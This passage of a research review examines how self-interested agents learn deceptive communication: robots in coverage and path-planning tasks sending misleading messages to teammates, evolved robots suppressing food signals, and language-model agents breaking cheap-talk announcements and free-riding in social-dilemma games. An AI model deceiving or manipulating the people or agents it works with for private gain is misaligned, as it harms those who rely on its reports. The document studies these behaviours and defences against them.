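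In the third task, path planning, sixteen robots move around a 12-by-12 grid laid out like a warehouse. Each robot has its own goal and earns 1 for every time step it spends there, up to 50 in one run. A cell can hold only one robot, so the robots compete for space on the way to their goals. Each robot knows the layout and its own goal but cannot see where the others are. Training took 16 million steps for the team and 35 million for the self-interested newcomer.

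In coverage training, a run ended early if any robot went ten steps without covering a new cell. This gave the self-interested robot some reason to leave cells for its teammates, because it could collect no more reward once the run ended. The final tests lasted a fixed 346 steps for coverage, the time one robot would need to cover the whole floor, and 288 steps for split coverage.

### Who gained and who lost

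The table gives the average return per robot over 100 test runs, with the standard deviation.

| Condition | Robots | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative, with messages | Cooperative | 67.1 ± 2.8 | 52.9 ± 0.5 | 29.1 ± 6.0 |
| All cooperative, no messages | Cooperative | 63.2 ± 5.9 | 38.9 ± 11.0 | 22.4 ± 6.6 |
| Newcomer sends messages | Cooperative | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 34.8 ± 3.0 | 8.9 ± 4.3 |
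| | Self-interested | 103.7 ± 21.1 | 90.9 ± 15.0 | 37.7 ± 10.1 |
| Newcomer silent | Cooperative | 58.6 ± 2.3 | 47.5 ± 1.9 | 28.0 ± 6.6 |
| | Self-interested | 45.5 ± 10.0 | 27.6 ± 9.4 | 17.8 ± 19.8 |
| After the team re-adapts | Cooperative | 60.8 ± 2.7 | 50.8 ± 1.4 | 27.1 ± 5.0 |
| | Self-interested | 32.9 ± 13.3 | 10.4 ± 6.8 | 5.6 ± 13.8 |

Sending messages instead of staying silent raised the self-interested agent's return by 128 per cent in coverage, 229 per cent in split coverage and 112 per cent in path planning. When silent, it had a lower return than its teammates in all three tasks, so selfish movement alone did not give it an advantage.

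The figures for the all-cooperative coverage teams cannot be averages over six robots. Six robots averaging 67.1 cells would have covered 403, but the floor has only about 346. In split coverage they would have covered 317, but half the grid has only 288. Multiplying by five gives 335.5 and 264.5, close to the totals in the other conditions. Either the cooperative team in this test had five robots, or someone divided a six-robot total by five. If it was a six-robot total, the comparable averages are about 55.9 and 44.1. In that case, a silent newcomer did not lower its teammates' coverage in either task, since they averaged 58.6 and 47.5 alongside it.

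The comparison between a silent newcomer and a communicating one does not depend on those figures. Multiplying each group's average by its number of robots shows how the newcomer's gain compares with its teammates' loss.

| Task | Newcomer's gain from messages | Teammates' combined loss | Team total, newcomer silent | Team total, newcomer sends messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 58.2 | 65.0 | 338.5 | 331.7 |
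| Split coverage | 63.3 | 63.5 | 265.1 | 264.9 |
| Path planning | 19.9 | 286.5 | 437.8 | 171.2 |

In the two coverage tasks, the messages mostly changed which robot covered each cell. The test was long enough for the team to cover almost everything in either case, so the team reward over the whole run fell by only 2 per cent in coverage and hardly at all in split coverage. The messages probably slowed the team down, but the total reward over a long run doesn't measure delay. In path planning, the newcomer's teammates lost about 14 units for every unit it gained through its messages, and the team total fell by 61 per cent. The team can't recover the time a robot spends blocked or on a detour, but another robot can still cover a cell that one misses.

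The averages are fairly precise despite the large standard deviations, because with 100 test runs the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. For the silent newcomer in path planning, the standard deviation exceeds the average, but the standard error is about 2, compared with a difference of 19.9. These figures describe variation between runs with finished policies. They don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the whole training process, which can produce quite different policies.

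It is also unclear whether the silent newcomer was trained without communication. Blumenkamp and Prorok describe the silent and communicating newcomers as two variants of the experiment, but they also plot tests of the final model with and without its messages. If the silent newcomer was the communicating one with its messages cut off, it had learned to move among teammates that it could mislead. A robot trained in silence from the start might then have earned more than 45.5, which would make the gain from communicating smaller than 128 per cent.

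### What the messages contained

A higher score shows that the messages affected the teammates, but not that they were false. To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter, a separate network that reconstructs a robot's map from its encoding. They trained it on 50,000 samples from cooperative robots and then applied it to every robot's messages.

Blumenkamp and Prorok scored the reconstructions by mean average precision, which is 1 when the interpreter identifies the right cells perfectly. The cooperative robots' messages scored 0.82 in coverage, 0.66 in split coverage and 1.00 in path planning, while the newcomer's scored 0.29, 0.11 and 0.32. When interpreted in the same way as the team's messages, the newcomer's messages described coverage that did not match its map, or a goal it did not have.

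A low score alone could mean that the newcomer was using a code the interpreter had never seen. To check how the listeners read the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok used a second interpreter, which reconstructed each robot's picture of the whole team's coverage from the output of that robot's graph network. In the examples they show, the teammates' pictures became wrong when the newcomer communicated. Together with the newcomer's gain, this meets the working definition of deception, although the evidence about the listeners comes from illustrations rather than a score over many runs.

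Piazza and Behzadan (2023), an outside group, reran the coverage task with the released code in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*. They trained a cooperative policy with five agents for 6 million steps and a self-interested one for another 6 million, then tested one self-interested agent with three cooperative teammates. As a control, they made the self-interested agent send correct messages, and the team did about as well as when that agent sent nothing. They therefore attribute most of the team's loss to false messages and little to the presence of a selfish competitor. The result also suggests that the loss did not come from withholding information, since the agent's silence hardly hurt the team.

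### Removing the contention

The two-cell example predicts that a self-interested agent will not learn to mislead teammates who cannot take anything from it. Blumenkamp and Prorok tested this by splitting the grid in two, with the newcomer in the left half and the cooperative robots in the right. Neither side could reach the other's cells, but they could still communicate.

The newcomer learned to cover its own half, and its teammates' return stayed level during its training. Switching its messages on or off made no difference to its return or theirs. When the researchers put the newcomer in the right half with its teammates, its return rose during training as theirs fell, and its messages again made a clear difference.

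This is good evidence that self-interest and a trusted channel are not enough to produce adversarial communication. It is weaker evidence that the newcomer's messages were truthful. A sender with nothing to gain from lying may have no incentive to be truthful either, so its messages could have become inaccurate without affecting anyone. The cooperative robots may also have had little use for reports about the half of the environment they could not enter.

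Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that adversarial communication emerges when agents draw their rewards from a finite pool or compete for resources. Their experiments compare settings with and without contention but do not test intermediate levels. They also do not cover other conflicts of interest, such as a sender that wants its teammates to do more of the shared work. The gradient would favour misleading messages in those cases too, because it depends only on whether a teammate's response raises the sender's return.

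Other experiments have found the same connection without passing training gradients through the listeners. According to *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), Floreano and colleagues found in 2007 that teams of robots competing for food developed signals that misled their competitors and so reduced competition.

### Letting the team adapt

In the last stage, the cooperative robots resumed training with the newcomer. In the coverage task, their average return recovered from 45.6 to 60.8, while the newcomer's fell from 103.7 to 32.9. In all three tasks, the newcomer ended up with less than it had earned when it sent no messages to the original team. Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that adaptation neutralises adversarial communication.

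The order of training affects how to interpret these results. The newcomer did well when it was the only one learning, and the team did well when it was the team's turn to learn. Piazza and Behzadan also let their team re-adapt, and they state that they held the self-interested policy fixed during that stage. A sender that keeps repeating the same false messages is much easier to counter than one that can change them.

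The team may have escaped the deception partly by changing its code. Piazza and Behzadan trained a message filter on the original team's messages, and it became ineffective after the team re-adapted. They suggest that the new messages probably fell outside the range the filter had learned. A newcomer that still used the old code would stand out. If it could train again, it might learn the new code and mislead the team again, but neither study tested a second round.

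Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together and studying equilibria to future work. In the contested-cell example, babbling is the only equilibrium because the sender always wants its teammate to stay away. At that equilibrium, the sender would earn only what it could have earned by staying silent. The score of 103.7 is therefore best read as measuring how far one learner can exploit teammates that cannot adapt, which is a risk for robots that stop learning once deployed. It does not predict what the agents would earn if they all kept learning.

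However, continued learning does not always protect a team. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) examines agents that share information across a network while they learn to maximise the team's average return. One agent that greedily maximised its own objective led all the others to maximise it too. The robots in the coverage task re-adapted using rewards from the simulator, which the newcomer could not falsify. The agents in the consensus network instead relied on one another for information about the objective, so a self-interested member could corrupt what its teammates learned.

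### Other architectures and more than one liar

The original result also holds with a different network. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) repeated the coverage experiment while developing a defence in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*. Messages travelled only one hop, and the encoder was trained beforehand to represent observations, so the cooperative robots' messages had more definite content. Each robot could also use its own observation without passing it through the communication network.

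Without the defence, the self-interested robot covered 430 per cent as much area as an average teammate, compared with about 227 per cent in the original experiment. Mitchell and colleagues also measured coverage after 58 steps, the time in which six perfectly efficient robots would finish. By then the team had covered only 64 per cent as much as a fully cooperative team, about the same as robots that did not communicate and moved at random with a preference for uncovered cells. The end-of-run totals in the first experiment could not show this delay.

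Both follow-up studies of the coverage task build on the original team's methods or code and use a single self-interested agent. Blumenkamp and Prorok left other proportions of cooperative and self-interested agents to future work. The closest later evidence comes from agents designed to do harm. Mitchell and colleagues tested a defence that allowed for only one hostile sender in a classification task with eight agents. The cooperative agents' accuracy fell from 77 per cent with one hostile sender to 58 per cent with two and 52 per cent with three. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) made two agents in a team of four malicious, and found that a message filter could still restore cooperation but took much longer to train.

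These results do not transfer directly to self-interested agents, because attackers share an aim while selfish agents compete with one another. In a frozen team, an extra liar would not reduce anyone's trust, since the listeners cannot learn from being misled. With four liars, the gain per liar would still have to fall, because covering 103.7 cells each would take about 415 cells, more than the floor contains.

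A recent experiment with language-model agents resembles the contested cell but has no frozen team and no gradient through the listener. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent knows the true values of a set of cells and reports them to a second agent, which has no other information and chooses first. The instructions reward both the joint result and individual advantage. The informed agent often altered the values slightly, most commonly reporting a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. The second agent then chose the overvalued cells and left the better ones to the first.

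## Messages about a joint project when one side knows more

In the coverage task, the self-interested robot gained by keeping its teammates away from a resource. In a joint project, an agent instead gains by getting its teammates to take part, and if it alone knows how much the project is worth, it can do this by overstating the value.

### An incentive that never changes direction

Suppose two players with 4 coins each play the public goods game, and only one of them, the informed player, knows the factor f. The partner knows only that f is equally likely to be 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. The players share the multiplied fund equally, so if the partner contributes its 4 coins, the informed player's payoff rises by 2f, whatever the informed player does. The partner's own payoff changes by 2f − 4 and the joint total by 4f − 4.

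| f | Effect of the partner's contribution on the informed player | On the partner | On the joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| 1.5 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| 2.5 | +5 | +1 | +6 |
| 3.5 | +7 | +3 | +10 |

A self-interested partner contributes only if it expects f to be above 2. Without information, its estimate is exactly 2, so a believable hint that f is higher or lower would settle its decision.

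However, every number in the informed player's column is positive. Unlike the scout robot, the informed player always wants its partner to contribute, so it would always send whichever message made a contribution more likely. As with Sally's claim to high ability, babbling is the only equilibrium, and the partner's estimate stays at 2.

Both players lose from this. If the partner could rely on honest reports, it would contribute only when the value was 2.5 or 3.5, and the informed player would average 3 coins per round and the partner 1. If the partner ignored the messages and contributed half the time, the averages would be 2 and 0. But once the partner believed the reports, the informed player could raise its average from 3 to 4 by lying about the low values.

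At f = 1.5 the lie raises the team's total, because it costs the partner 1 and brings the sender 3. A cooperative partner, which values the joint total, would contribute at 1.5 without the lie and needs a warning only at 0.5. A self-interested informed player has no reason to give that warning, because it still gains 1 from the partner's coins.

### Agents with equal and unequal information

Orzan and colleagues trained agents on this game in a 2023 workshop paper. The journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), has the same main conclusions. Each round used one of the four values of f, so the agents had to learn a single policy for games where contributing was wasteful, helped only the group, or benefited everyone. Some agents saw the exact value of f, while others saw f plus noise drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

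One network turned an agent's observation into a symbol from a fixed set, and another turned the observation and the incoming symbols into a decision. Each agent learned from its own reward with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. To encourage agents to use the channel, Orzan and colleagues added the signalling and listening objectives that Eccles and colleagues had proposed.

When both agents were uncertain, σ was 0.5 and both sent messages. When only one was uncertain, σ was 2 and only the informed agent sent messages. Some uncertain agents also had a noise model, which converted a noisy reading into a probability for each possible value of f. The table gives average contribution rates over 80 runs, first without messages and then with them.

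| Agent | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 2.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both informed | 0% → 8% | 2% → 32% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 95% |
| Both uncertain | 0% → 10% | 20% → 54% | 76% → 78% | 97% → 93% |
| Both uncertain, noise model | 0% → 18% | 16% → 65% | 76% → 92% | 98% → 99% |
| Uncertain partner of an informed agent | 17% → 95% | 36% → 96% | 61% → 97% | 80% → 97% |
| The informed agent in that pair | 0% → 9% | 1% → 17% | 100% → 89% | 100% → 90% |
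| Uncertain partner with noise model | 36% → 47% | 54% → 64% | 68% → 77% | 84% → 85% |

When the agents were equally uncertain, messages raised cooperation most at f = 1.5, the social dilemma. Each contribution adds a fixed amount to each payoff, so cooperation rates also determine the average payoffs. Agents with the noise model earned 8.09 coins per round with messages and 7.67 without. Agents without the noise model gained only 0.05 from messages. Two informed agents earned 0.12 less with messages, because their gains at f = 1.5 did not make up for more frequent mistakes in the other games.

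With unequal uncertainty, the partner contributed in nearly every round, even when this cost it 3 coins. The informed agent's average payoff rose from about 7.5 to 8.7, and the partner's fell from about 7.5 to 6.9. Orzan and colleagues conclude that the informed agent learned to deceive its partner. They also say that communication helped the partner in the two cooperative games, where its contribution rate rose to 97 per cent. But the partner contributed almost as often when f was 0.5, so the messages had not helped it tell the games apart. It would have earned more by ignoring the messages and relying on its own poor readings.

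The joint total still rose by about half a coin, because some of the extra contributions were made when f was 1.5 or higher. A designer tracking only the team reward would have judged the channel a modest success.

### Why the agents departed from the theory

In the derivation, the listener stops responding to a sender that always wants the same thing, but the trained partner kept responding. Training divided each reward by the largest one possible in that game. After this scaling, contributing lowered the partner's reward by 0.6 at f = 0.5 but raised it by only 0.21 at f = 3.5. The partner would therefore have done better on its training reward by never contributing.

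The added listening objective may be part of the explanation. It rewards a listener for acting differently after a message than it would after a blank one (all zeros). Because a message always arrives in these games, a listener can earn the full bonus without any information about f by contributing after every message, as long as its policy would withhold after a blank one. The objective does not itself favour contributing over withholding, but the sender's training reinforces whichever symbols lead to contributions. The signalling objective also works against the predicted outcome, because it penalises a sender that always sends the same symbol. The workshop paper includes no comparison without these two objectives, so it does not show how much of the exploitation would remain.

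The extra cooperation between equally uncertain agents is hard to explain as an exchange of information. With σ = 0.5, an agent that contributes whenever its reading is above 2 contributes 16 per cent of the time at f = 1.5 and 84 per cent at f = 2.5. If two agents honestly pooled their readings, the rates would be about 8 and 92 per cent. The agents with the noise model reached 92 per cent at f = 2.5, but at f = 1.5 their contributions became four times as common, when better information should have made them rarer. Orzan and colleagues leave this effect to future work.

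The experiments with three agents give further reason for caution about contribution rates. In these games an individual gains by contributing only if f is above 3, and the experiments used six values of f from 0.5 to 5.5. When all three agents were uncertain about f and had the noise model, messages raised contributions from 1 to 73 per cent at f = 0.5, where every coin in the fund loses half its value, and lowered them from 97 to 82 per cent at f = 5.5. The average payoff hardly changed, at 10.5 coins with messages and 10.4 without. When all three knew f exactly, messages cut contributions at f = 3.5 from 95 to 33 per cent.

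In teams of three, an informed agent again exploited its two uncertain partners in the low-value games. The noise model had protected the partner in pairs, but it did not protect these partners. At f = 0.5, they contributed 77 per cent of the time with the noise model and 54 per cent without it. The evidence that modelling uncertainty prevents exploitation therefore comes only from pairs.

### People tell the truth more often than the theory predicts

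Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, gave people a similar problem. Groups of three stayed together for ten rounds, and in each round every member either kept a token or put it into a fund. A token in the fund paid each member 1.1 or nothing, with equal probability. Each member received a private signal, "high" or "low", that was correct 80 per cent of the time, and then sent one of those two words to the others.

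If a player knows only that their own signal is high, the expected return on a contributed token is 0.88, so a self-interested player keeps the token. The expected return exceeds 1 only if all three signals are high. Cox and Stoddard prove that messages cannot produce contributions in equilibrium because, as in the two-player game, a player with a low signal would always say "high" to encourage the others to contribute.

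Players sent truthful messages 98 per cent of the time after a high signal and 89 per cent after a low one. Of the 96 participants who could send messages, 75 told the truth in all ten rounds, and honesty did not decline towards the end. Players followed the majority of their three pieces of information in 83.5 per cent of decisions. Communication corrected many players whose own signal was wrong, but made little difference to those whose signal was right.

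The participants were not indifferent to the incentive to lie. Cox and Stoddard calculated its size on the assumption that the other two players are honest and follow the majority. A false "high" then benefits the sender only if the true return is high, which has a probability of 0.2 after a low signal, and if the other two signals are split, which has a probability of 0.32. In that case it brings in two contributions worth 1.1 each, so the expected gain is

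0.2 × 0.32 × 2 × 1.1 ≈ 0.14,

or 14 per cent of a token. In one further version of the game the possible returns were 0.3 and 0.8, so other people's contributions were valuable even in the bad state, and the gain from lying rose to 26 per cent. In another the signals were correct only 70 per cent of the time, and it rose to 28 per cent. Participants with low signals lied significantly more often in both versions, and communication improved their decisions less.

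Participants were substantially less truthful when they had to specify in advance what they would say after each possible signal. A trained agent's policy resembles such a plan, though it results from optimisation rather than a person's choice.

In a larger group, a lie can sway more contributors but is less likely to tip the majority, so group size has opposing effects on the incentive to lie. Cox, De Geest and colleagues (2026), in *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods*, compared groups of 3, 7 and 21, using returns of 1.2 and 0.04 and signals that were correct 70 per cent of the time. They expected the most lying in groups of 7 and the least in groups of 21.

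| | Group of 3 | Group of 7 | Group of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a false "high", as a share of the endowment | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| Truthful messages after a low signal | 79% | 75% | 75% |
| Contributions after a wrongly low signal, without → with messages | 18% → 51% | 19% → 66% | 23% → 68% |
| Contributions after a wrongly high signal, without → with messages | 73% → 51% | 78% → 40% | 70% → 36% |

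Honesty fell slightly as groups grew and did not recover in the largest groups. Cox and colleagues suggest that people may notice how many others they could sway more readily than how rarely one message decides the outcome. Communication still helped the larger groups more, because the majority view among 21 mostly honest reports is much more reliable than the majority view among three.

People in these experiments acted somewhat like a mixed team. Many told the truth even when it lowered their own payoff, and many contributed when two of the three pieces of information were favourable, although the contributor's expected return was only 0.88. Cox and Stoddard cite an experiment by Gneezy in which people chose a selfish outcome less often when they had to lie to get it, which suggests that some people are averse to lying itself. Agents trained only on their own payoffs have no such aversion,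 so the experiments mainly show what a channel can achieve when most senders are honest.

Participants' trust also depended on what they saw. In the original game, if a group member had said "high", had not been contradicted by both of the others and still kept the token, the odds that someone else would contribute in later rounds when most messages were favourable fell by 77 per cent.

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation across social dilemmas in general. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which are closer to what artificial agents exchange. Communication also had a stronger effect in larger groups.

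Communication helps on average, but not in every experiment. In one that Cox and Stoddard describe, numerical messages and non-binding promises did not raise contributions on their own, but did when combined with the possibility of punishment. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports on strangers who could make public statements before a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not increase efficient play and sometimes reduced it, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to an action.

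### Robots that stop advertising their food

The trained agents and the people had to send something in every round, but the robots in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) did not have to signal. The study simulated colonies of ten robots in a 3 m by 3 m arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each time step at the food and lost one for each step at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, visible to the other robots, without penalty. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

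The robots' genes set the weights of a small neural network, and the robots did not learn during their lives. An evolutionary algorithm selected, recombined and mutated the genes over 500 generations of 100 colonies. Floreano and colleagues compared colonies of identical robots with colonies of unrelated ones, and selected parents either by their own scores or by their colony's average. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times. Selection on individual scores works like a local reward, and selection on colony scores works like a team reward. Identical robots share an interest under both, because a robot that helps a colony-mate helps a copy of its own genes.

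The lights improved foraging in three of the four combinations. Among identical robots selected by colony, 12 of the 20 runs produced robots that lit up near food and approached blue light. The other eight produced robots that lit up near poison, most of which avoided the light. The food signal led to a higher average score (260 against 197), but no run switched from one code to the other in the last 200 generations. A change by senders or listeners alone would have broken the existing code.

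The lights lowered the colony's performance when the robots were unrelated and selected by individual score. In every run the robots tended to light up when far from the food, and in 17 of the 20 runs the others were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues call this deceptive signalling. They suggest that light at first indicated where food was, because robots emitted it at random and gathered around food. Robots therefore evolved an attraction to light, and emitting it away from food then became advantageous because it drew competitors away.

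Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied this last case more closely and called the outcome suppression. They first forced robots to emit light at random half the time. As the robots got better at finding food, light became a better guide to where it was. When emission could evolve, the information in the light peaked at 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 in generation 16, then fell sharply until generation 46. By the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never emitted light near food.

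The two descriptions are compatible because one concerns how each robot behaves and the other concerns the combined effect. Suppose eight robots are at the food and each lights up 12 per cent of the time, while the two elsewhere each light up 48 per cent of the time. Each robot is four times as likely to emit light when it is away from the food, which looks deceptive. But on average there is about one light at the food and one elsewhere in the arena, so following a light is still better than wandering at random. The robots in the experiment remained slightly attracted to light until the end.

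Silence can be more stable than lying because a consistent lie still carries information. If robots lit up only when away from food, their competitors would do best to avoid the light, which would help them find the food sooner. A robot that stays dark gives its competitors no signal to reinterpret, so changes in how they respond to light cannot hurt it.

Complete silence did not evolve. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up near food, and selection against doing so weakened. In the final generations, 11.2 per cent of the robots still emitted light more than half the time they were near food. To test whether random mutation was maintaining the signal, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its previous value in the second half of a run. Robots then lit up near food 8 per cent of the time instead of 12,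 but the light remained as informative because more robots were gathered near the food.

Silence, like babbling, can also persist among agents whose interests match, even when signalling would help them. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of identical robots that shared a score for time spent on food. When the robots had a compass that pointed to the food, signalling disappeared because it added nothing. Without the compass, one of three runs still produced no signal, as did one of three in a larger arena. In the larger arena, the silent pair spent 39 per cent of its time on the food, compared with 55 per cent for a pair that signalled when it found food.

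## Language-model agents with private incentives

A language-model agent usually gets its private incentive from its instructions. An experimenter describes a game, lists the payoffs and tells the model to maximise its own total. The model's parameters stay the same while it plays. In the coverage task, by contrast, an algorithm adjusted the self-interested robot's messages over millions of steps until they raised its return. Language models share a language before the game begins, so a listener understands "I will contribute" in the first round.

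Payoff calculations still show which actions and messages would benefit a language-model agent, but they predict its behaviour less reliably. Training on a local reward makes an agent less likely to send messages that lower its own return. A prompted agent gets no such training, so it can keep sending a message that hurts it, or never tell a lie that would benefit it. But language-model agents don't have to invent a code, so the lack of one cannot explain poor communication. An observer can also compare an agent's words with the facts without training an interpreter to decode them.

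### Announcements in six games

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six well-known games for ten rounds each, and instructed every agent to maximise its own payout. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan stating its intended action and what it would announce. The agents then made public cheap-talk announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and finally chose their actions in private. After each round, every agent saw all the actions and payoffs and rated its trust in each of the others. These ratings became part of its instructions for the next round.

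The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups of five copies of one model. Each percentage comes from 20 groups.

| Game | Choice and payoffs | GPT-5.2 | Claude-Opus-4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Order an expensive or a cheap dish, then split the bill equally | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 | 49% | 37% | 99% |
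| Tragedy of the commons | Keep a catch of up to 5 fish, unless the total exceeds 15 | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteering pays 0; declining pays 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | Contribute up to 5 tokens, with f = 1.5 | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | Receive 3 times the group's lowest effort, minus 2 times one's own | 15% | 0% | 25% |

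Each model was fairly honest in some games and broke most of its announcements in others, so a single honesty score would mean little. The low rates of broken announcements in the weakest-link game are consistent with its payoffs, since only the lowest effort counts and an agent that promises high effort but makes a low one gains nothing from its teammates' extra work. Claude agents announced and delivered the maximum effort in every round of this game.

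### Broken announcements without exploitation

In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in value and adds 6 to the bill, but pays only 1.2 of that. The diner therefore gains 3.8 and each of the others loses 1.2, whatever the others order. Each diner earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

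GPT and Llama agents both broke nearly all their announcements in this game, but in opposite directions. GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each. Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. By ordering cheap, a Llama agent gave up 3.8 and left its companions better off than its announcement suggested. This false announcement does not meet the working definition of deception because the sender did not gain from it. The agents' trust ratings did not capture this difference. Although nearly all Llama agents were cooperating, they gave each other an average of 1.07 out of 5, where 1 means the other agent will definitely defect or lie.

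Llama agents followed a similar pattern in the El Farol game. Almost all of them announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home. Announcing a visit might keep others away, but the agent benefits only if it then goes.

Broken promises can also hurt everyone. In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, 98 per cent of Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did in any of the 20 groups, so every agent lost 5. A promise to volunteer gives the others a reason to decline, and the speaker can safely break it only if another agent volunteers anyway.

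GPT agents broke 10 per cent of their announcements in the first round of this game and about a third from the fourth round onwards. Shi and colleagues suggest that these agents learned to free-ride as others showed a willingness to volunteer. If so, they did it badly, since their payoff averaged −0.73, whereas agents that volunteered at random with the equilibrium probability would have averaged 0. The GPT agents' average implies that nobody volunteered in between 15 and 26 per cent of rounds.

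### Honest free-riding

In the public goods game, each token an agent contributes returns 0.3 to that agent and 1.5 to the whole group. The agents' average payoff is 5 plus half their average contribution, so readers can calculate the average contribution from the payoffs.

| Model | Announcements broken, first → last round | Average contribution, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% → 5% | 0.2 → 0.1 tokens |
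| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 100% → 8% | 0 → 2.1 tokens |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 89% → 90% | 2.0 → 0.4 tokens |

GPT and Claude agents both became much more truthful, but for different reasons. GPT agents began by promising contributions they did not make. They gave about one token each in the second round, then gradually stopped both promising and contributing, so by the end they truthfully announced that they would give almost nothing. Claude agents also started with empty promises, but they increasingly made contributions and announced them accurately. A designer who measured only honesty would rate the two groups about equally in the last round, even though Claude agents earned 6.07 each and GPT agents earned 5.03.

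Agents in the repeated game could develop reputations, since they knew who had made each announcement and later saw whether it was true. The prompts did not reveal which round would be the last, so agents could not reason backwards from it. Under these conditions, contributions rose among Claude agents and fell among the others.

### What a private plan can show

Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from it. In the diner's dilemma, more than 99 per cent of the announcements broken by GPT and Llama agents were premeditated. In the volunteer's dilemma, less than 5 per cent of the announcements broken by GPT agents were premeditated. These agents usually changed their plans after hearing the announcements, perhaps because it seemed that somebody else would volunteer.

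A written plan is weak evidence of intent. Shi and colleagues caution that the plan is text generated by the model and may not reflect the process that produces its action. In their procedure, the prompts for the announcement and the final action also both contained the earlier plan, so an agent that simply tends to stay consistent with text in its prompt would appear to carry out a premeditated lie. The planning prompt contained separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

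A plan also doesn't show whether the agent meant to create a false belief. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents planned almost all of their broken announcements, yet those announcements brought them no benefit. An experimenter could apply Ward and colleagues' causal definition by telling the agent that its companions have already ordered. If the agent still announced the wrong dish, it could not have done so to influence their orders.

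### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also put one agent among four copies of a different model. All the agents had the same instructions, so these were not mixed teams in the usual sense. But Llama agents behaved much like cooperative teammates in the diner's dilemma, and agents running other models profited from them. The table gives average payoffs when the single agent announced first.

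| Single agent | Four others | Single agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The payoff gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. According to Shi and colleagues, they arise because Llama agents treat an announcement as a commitment and adjust to it, while GPT and Claude agents treat it as cheap talk. When a Llama agent announced last, after seeing all the other announcements, its payoff among GPT agents fell further, from 0.82 to 0.23, which is consistent with it relying on those announcements.

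Other results fit less well. Shi and colleagues measured how often an agent's action matched another agent's announcement. When one Llama agent played among Claude agents, its actions matched their announcements 55 per cent of the time, while their actions matched its announcements 80 per cent of the time. The Claude agents' actions could match the Llama agent's announcements without being influenced by them if both sides announced the expensive dish and the Claude agents always ordered it. The payoffs also imply that a single GPT agent among Llama agents ordered the expensive dish about a third of the time when it announced first and nearly always when it announced last, so it did not simply defect regardless of what was said. With two Llama agents among three GPT agents, the payoff gap reversed, and the Llama agents earned 4.38 while the GPT agents earned 1.53.

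Any agent that sometimes orders the cheap option will earn less than companions who always order the expensive one, even if nobody listens to the announcements. To tell whether excessive trust also plays a role, an experimenter would have to change the announcements while holding everything else fixed, as in the influence measure proposed by Lowe and colleagues.

A payoff gap also does not show that the higher-earning agent made the others worse off. The largest gap occurred in El Farol, where a single Claude agent announcing last earned 8.55 and the four Llama agents earned 0.04 each. The Llama agents mostly stayed at home, as they did when no Claude agent was present, and they earned no less than they did without one. In the diner's dilemma, however, the Llama agents earned 2.99 among themselves and only 1.95 with a Claude agent that announced first.

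### Free-riding by reasoning models

Some language models free-ride even when not told to maximise anything. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a public goods game with seven copies of a model. In each of 15 rounds, each agent chose one of two groups and how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's fund, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally within the group. In one of the two groups, members could then reward or punish each other. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions stated no goal.

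The study compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
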